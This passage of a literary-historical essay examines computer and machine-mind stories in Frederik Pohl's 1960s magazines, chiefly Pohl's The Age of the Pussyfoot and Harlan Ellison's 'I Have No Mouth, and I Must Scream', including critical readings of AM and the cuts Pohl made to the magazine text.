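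The end of the novel is about who controls the central computer. A captive alien escapes with Forrester's unwitting help, and most of humanity, expecting an invasion, commits suicide to hide in the freezers. A club opposed to technology then takes over the computer systems, with help from the aliens, and turns the terminals against Forrester. Unable to call anyone, he walks up to an automatic medical machine and cuts his throat in front of it. The machine's instruction to save lives overrides whatever the club has added, so it gets him to the human technicians, who are still awake and can help him stop the revolt.

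*Starchild* had used a similar danger a few months earlier. In both stories, everyone relies on one computer, and a few people who reach its controls can do enormous harm. Someone who had just seen time-sharing could reasonably worry about this, though a central computer also gives a novelist an easy way to create a worldwide crisis in the last chapters. The harm doesn't begin with a machine that wants power in either story, and Forrester even survives because a machine sticks to its program.

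### "Perhaps not even five decades"

When the serial became a book in 1969, Pohl added an afterword, which *From the Heart of Europe* dates to 1968. He was no longer happy with the date of 2527. "I do not really think it will be that long," he wrote. "Not five centuries. Perhaps not even five decades."

Five decades from 1968 ends in 2018. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, 39 years after the afterword and six years before Pohl's death. By about 2015, an ordinary smartphone did most of what the joymaker does, including messages, payments, shopping, maps, reference books and spoken questions, though it couldn't pour a drink or inject a drug. Pohl expected the portable part to have little computing power, but a phone has far more than the large computers that inspired him. He was still partly right, since phones send a good deal of their work to big computers elsewhere.

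But the afterword was about the world of the novel, not only the joymaker. That world routinely revives the frozen dead and has colonists on Mars, and neither had happened by 2018. Pohl was right about the gadget, which arrived years before then, but badly wrong about the medicine. He also qualified his prediction with "perhaps", and the sentence doesn't commit him to a view on machine intelligence, because the joymaker only needs to understand requests and carry them out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the novel short of vitality but singles out this prediction as interesting.

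### What he said outside his fiction

Pohl's editorials, memoir and interviews contain no known statement from 1961 to 1969 on whether a computer could think. He may have written one, since he had so many issues to fill. His March 1967 editorial appeared with Ellison's story and is best read beside it.

The issues that carried his own computer serials would have been an obvious place to discuss the subject, but his editorials there seem to have been about other things:

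- February 1965: "Science Fiction in Academe", in *If*, for February 1965, with the second part of *Starchild*.
- March 1965: "What Fans Do", in *If*, for March 1965, with the last part.
- October 1965: an editorial in *Galaxy*'s fifteenth-anniversary issue, with the first part of *Pussyfoot*. Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, October 1965* notes that it is signed "The Editor" and that the contents page credits Pohl.
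- December 1965: "To the Stars". Black Gate's *Galaxy, December 1965* describes it as being about Robert Enzmann, who thought that ships able to reach Pluto in a few weeks would be possible in about twenty years.
- February 1966: "The Business of Science", which Menrva Books lists in the issue with the last part of *Pussyfoot*.

An *If* editorial of April 1969, *What We Think With*, is closer to the subject. It discusses the idea that tools made humans as much as humans made tools. Using large bones as weapons required agility, which required more nerve connections and therefore a bigger brain. The editorial also introduces a new book by H. Chandler Elliott, a professor of anatomy who also wrote science fiction. But the editorial is about human thinking, and a theory of how brains evolved doesn't settle whether a computer could do the same thinking.

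Later in 1969, when Ejler Jakobsson had taken over as editor and Pohl was "editor emeritus", Worlds of IF ran Pohl's piece "Machines That Teach". He had written about the joymaker teaching children four years earlier, so he had evidently kept up an interest in the subject.

In *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, a 1970s lecture on what science fiction was for, Pohl argued that correct predictions are mostly luck and that the best science fiction looks at our own world from outside. He also discussed warning stories, which follow a present trend until it becomes a disaster. He was talking mainly about other books, and some years after the Planning Machine, so the lecture doesn't show that he meant the Machine as a warning of this kind. He mentioned machines with human personalities in Cordwainer Smith's stories without saying whether he thought them possible. When he called man "the thinking animal",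 he was comparing people with other animals, not with computers.

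## Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and the last issues, 1967 to 1969

### The Hugo winners' issue

Pohl got "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" for an issue celebrating If's first Hugo. The magazine won the award at the World Science Fiction Convention in Cleveland, over Labor Day weekend in 1966, and Pohl decided to collect as many of the year's other winners as he could in one issue. Harlan Ellison had won for "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman", a story about a prankster in a society that punishes lateness, which Pohl had printed in Galaxy in December 1965. Ellison's Star Trek episode "The City on the Edge of Forever" (1967) won him another Hugo, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ellison, Harlan*.

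Pohl's editorial for March 1967, "The Hugo Winners", introduces the authors by their awards. Isaac Asimov had won best series of all time for the Foundation stories, and Roger Zelazny had tied with Frank Herbert for best novel. Herbert had been in hospital and his story wasn't ready in time, and the artist Frank Frazetta was too busy to finish a cover. L. Sprague de Camp, the convention's guest of honor, supplied a poem. Pohl also thanks the readers and lists some upcoming authors. He doesn't mention computers or say what any of the issue's stories are about.

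Pohl doesn't seem to have asked for a computer story either. Asimov, the best-known writer of robot stories, gave him "The Billiard Ball", in which a physicist may have murdered a rival by bouncing a billiard ball into an anti-gravity field.

Ellison said in one account that he wrote the story's 6,500 words in a single night, and in his original introduction that they took a year and a half. If the introduction is right, he must have started by about the middle of 1965, before the Harlequin story had appeared and long before Pohl could have wanted anything for this issue. Perhaps he had the idea for a long time and then wrote it down quickly. The title came from his friend William Rotsler, who had used it as the caption to a cartoon of a rag doll with no mouth. A drawing of a mouthless figure by the artist Dennis Smith also helped prompt the story, so Ellison may well have thought of the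 ending before he thought of the computer.

### The story as If printed it

The story opens with a body hanging upside down in a cavern, its throat cut. It appears to be Gorrister's, but then Gorrister walks up and looks at it. The computer AM has staged the scene to amuse itself. Gorrister and four others have lived inside AM for 109 years, and everyone else on Earth is dead.

Gorrister has told the history of AM a thousand times because it soothes Benny, who is mad. The Cold War became a third world war, which grew so complicated that China, Russia and the United States each built an underground computer to help run it. They kept adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the planet. One day AM woke up, linked itself together and started "feeding all the killing data" until only five people were left. Gorrister can't say how AM woke, but like Heinlein's Mike, it was a computer that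 people kept adding to until it had a mind.

The letters AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then Adaptive Manipulator and, when it was already too late, Aggressive Menace. The machine chose the name AM for itself, as in "I think, therefore I am".

AM stops the five from ageing and remakes them as it likes. Benny was a handsome professor and now looks like a chimpanzee. Gorrister, once a peace marcher and conscientious objector, now shrugs at everything. AM makes Nimdok use that name because it enjoys strange sounds. Ellen, the only woman, has sex with the men in turn. Ted, the narrator, believes AM has hardly changed him.

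Nimdok has a vision of canned food in some ice caverns about a hundred miles away, and the five set out to find it. Benny tries to escape on the way, and AM blinds him. A hurricane then throws them far off course. It comes from the wings of an enormous bird, which AM has put beneath the North Pole. AM tells them they may kill the bird if they want to eat, and gives them two bows, some arrows and a water pistol.

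When the wind stops, Ted falls and blacks out, and AM enters his mind and shows him a message on a steel pillar. In it, AM says that if the word "hate" covered every tiny part of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, that would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans. AM gives no reason, but Ted does: "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it." AM could exist but could not wander or belong anywhere. It killed nearly everyone in a rage, found that it was still trapped, and kept five people to punish forever.

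This motive is memorable but not entirely convincing. AM can make a bird with a head the size of a mansion, so it can evidently do a lot with its thoughts. Ellison later explained that AM has great powers but is still only steel and electronics and can't go anywhere, and he compared it to an unloved child. Presumably it lacks any life outside itself. Ted also weakens his own explanation by adding that all machines have always loathed the people who built them. If that were true, AM would have hated humans however much freedom they had given it.

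When the five reach the ice caverns, they find a pile of cans and nothing to open them with. Benny attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face. AM has kept them all alive and prevented every suicide, but it can't revive the dead, and Ted realizes it may not be quick enough to prevent a murder. He kills Benny and Gorrister with spears of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen.

Ted is now AM's only victim. He thinks some hundreds of years have passed, and he is a soft, slow, jelly-like thing that can't harm itself. AM has left his mind intact but plays with his sense of time, and Ted once took ten months to say "now". He is a little happier because the others are safe, but he says AM has won.

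### How far to trust Ted

Ted narrates the whole story, and he is unreliable, since AM has plainly done something to his mind. He says that the other four hate him because he is the youngest and the least altered, and that he is the only one still sane. A few lines later the mood passes and he begins to cry.

Diane Andrews Henningfeld, an English professor, takes this furthest in *Critical Essay on "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream"* (2002). Henningfeld starts with Ted's insistence that Ellen enjoys her position, which is hard to believe of anyone starving inside a torture machine. If he is wrong about her, he may be wrong about the others too, and the killings might be the act of a paranoid man and not a rescue. Ted seems to worry about this himself. He recalls Ellen's dying expression, says it might have meant thank you, and adds, "It's possible. Please." Henningfeld also asks whether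 there were ever five survivors, since nothing outside Ted's account confirms it.

Nothing in the story rules that out, but assuming it would make almost any reading pointless. It is more useful to doubt only Ted's explanation for AM's hatred. AM says that it hates people, but Ted is the one who attributes this to its being a mind with nothing to do, and he does so just after AM has been inside his head. He may have understood AM perfectly, AM may have put the idea there, or he may be describing his own situation.

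### A warning, and a bad god

Ellison said he meant the story as a warning about the misuse of technology, especially military technology. The literary scholar Darren Harris-Fain quotes a fitting remark Ellison made about a screenplay of Asimov's *I, Robot*, that if people have madness in them and program machines, the machines will be mad too. In *Created in the Image of God*, Harris-Fain (1991) also points out that Ellison had put a similar supercomputer in a 1960 novel, where Asimov's Laws of Robotics kept it benevolent. AM began as a weapon and had no such laws.

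On this view, AM is cruel because its makers built it to kill. Ted thinks it is cruel because they gave it a mind and left it trapped. The two explanations are compatible, but the first is a reason to stop handing wars to computers, while the second is a reason to hesitate before making a conscious machine for any purpose. Ellison's comments mostly support the first explanation, and the most quoted parts of the story support the second.

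Many critics have been more interested in AM as a god. AM sends the five manna that tastes disgusting, appears to them as a burning bush, and has a choir of angels deliver Ellen and Nimdok's mangled bodies after an earthquake. Its name recalls the God of Exodus, who tells Moses "I am that I am". Ted decides that if there is a God, the God is AM. Harris-Fain quotes John B. Ower, who argues that when people made the computer, they parodied their own creation by God and enlarged their own faults in it. Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds* describes the computer as perhaps the most awesome technology of the century in its implications. LitCharts' study guide *God Humans and Free Will* distinguishes AM from a real god because AM can sustain and change life but can't create it.

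Harris-Fain thinks Ted proves better than AM. Both are full of hatred, but Ted overcomes his long enough to free the others, even though this leaves him alone with AM forever. Ellison agreed, and called the story "positive, humanistic, upbeat". That description is surprising given the ending, but it makes sense if the killings are what Ted says they are. Henningfeld's doubts about Ted therefore seriously weaken the hopeful reading, but they weaken the story's warning much less, because AM is just as dangerous if Ted is deluded.

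Charles Sullivan compared AM with Heinlein's Mike in a 1983 essay, which Encyclopedia.com's entry on *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* summarizes. He took them as models of what people expect from computers, with AM hindering humanity and Mike helping it. The last part of Heinlein's serial had run in If in April 1966, less than a year before Ellison's story.

Of the main machine-mind stories in Pohl's magazines, Ellison's comes closest to the old plot that Ascher had thought out of fashion. AM acts on a grudge, unlike the berserkers, which follow orders. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* describes such rage against human creators as common in stories about conscious machines, so the theme evidently came back into fashion.

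### What Pohl cut

Pohl was notorious for changing titles, but he kept Ellison's long one. He did edit the story, which Ellison called bowdlerizing. Ellison recalled that Pohl had objected to "the difficult sections" because they might offend the mothers of If's young readers.

Harris-Fain compared the If text with the versions in four of Ellison's books, the first published a month later, in April 1967. He found that Pohl had removed a reference to masturbation and all mention of Benny's former homosexuality and of his genitals, which AM had enlarged. Pohl had also toned down some of Ted's abuse of Ellen.

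The If version still contains a good deal of sex. Ellen takes Ted "twice out of turn", AM giggles whenever she has sex with one of the men, and Ted calls her a slut and a bitch. The term "douche-bag", which Henningfeld quotes from a later text, does not appear. Pohl kept the violence, including the face-eating, and Ted's remarks about Jesus and God, and he was apparently not worried about children reading about a computer that had exterminated humanity.

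The cuts made one part of the story hard to follow. When Benny tries to escape, Ellen begs the others to get him down, and Ted says they all saw through her concern. The only explanation printed in If was that AM had made Benny "like an animal in many ways". In the restored text, Ted believes she prefers Benny to the other men because of what AM did to his body. That is also why she looks relieved when AM has done nothing worse than blind him. Magazine readers would have had trouble guessing the reason for her relief.

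One cut did concern the machine. In the restored text, Ted refers to masturbation when he describes AM torturing them, in a sentence about heat, cold and locusts. The If text has only "we had to take it or die". The cut removed a blunt statement that AM does all this for its own gratification, but the idea remains, because elsewhere AM giggles, has its fun and treats the five as toys. None of the passages Pohl is known to have cut affects AM's history, its motive or the limits of its power.

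The If text also lacks the "talk-fields", strips of punched computer tape that divide up the story in later printings. Their teleprinter code spells out "I think, therefore I am" in English and Latin. It isn't clear whether Pohl left them out or Ellison added them afterwards. Even the book versions printed them garbled or in the wrong places until *The Essential Ellison* (1987). They are the only part of the story that Ted doesn't narrate, so If's readers had nothing directly from AM, though few people could have read the code anyway.

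Ellison, not Pohl, was responsible for some of the differences. He revised the story in 1979 for *The Fantasies of Harlan Ellison*, and some of the most quoted lines about AM date from that revision. In it, Ted says that he usually thought of AM as "it, without a soul", and at other times as a father, "God as Daddy the Deranged". He also says outright that AM was a machine, not God. The If version only calls AM a machine at that point, though Ted says later, when AM can't revive the dead, that "he was not God". Ellison also mixed "he" and "it" more deliberately in the revision. In a sentence that LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* quotes from the later text, AM is ruthless with "its own life", where the If version has "his own life". Ted's uncertainty about whether AM is a person or a thing is much clearer in the later text than in the one Pohl bought.

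Small slips can also mislead. In the If version, Ted complains that Ellen has "five men all to herself", though there are only four. Harris-Fain found the same number in two of Ellison's books and was ready to argue that AM was the fifth man, until he looked at later editions and asked Ellison.

### How readers took it

Ellison's story won the 1968 Hugo for best short story. His collection was out by then, so some voters may have read it there rather than in *If*. Steve (2022), in *Diary Review*, gave the story four points and Asimov's "The Billiard Ball", from the same issue, five.

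Pohl evidently remained happy to be associated with the story. Worlds Without End's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* lists it among the contents of *Worlds of If: A Retrospective Anthology* (1986), which he edited with Joseph D. Olander and Martin Harry Greenberg.

### Two later computers

Pohl kept printing computer stories until near the end of his editorship. Robert Silverberg's "Going Down Smooth", in Galaxy for August 1968, has another narrator who insists on being sane, this time a computer. It treats psychiatric patients, a job that Philip K. Dick had given to a coin-operated robot four years earlier. The computer has begun to hallucinate, and seems to have picked up its troubles from its patients.

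The idea is close to Ellison's remark about mad programmers and mad machines, except that nobody here meant any harm and the computer went mad by doing its job. Silverberg also lets the machine speak for itself at length, which Ellison never does. The computer is about as unreliable as Ted, so this doesn't make it much easier to know what is happening.

Mack Reynolds's *The Computer Conspiracy*, which If began to serialize in November 1968, is more of a thriller. Reynolds was interested in a society that keeps its information in computers and what people might do to control them. The plot doesn't require the computers to have feelings or even minds. Pohl had used a similar struggle for control in *Starchild* and *The Age of the Pussyfoot*. Reynolds's serial was one of the last that Pohl ran in If before Guinn sold the magazines in March 1969.
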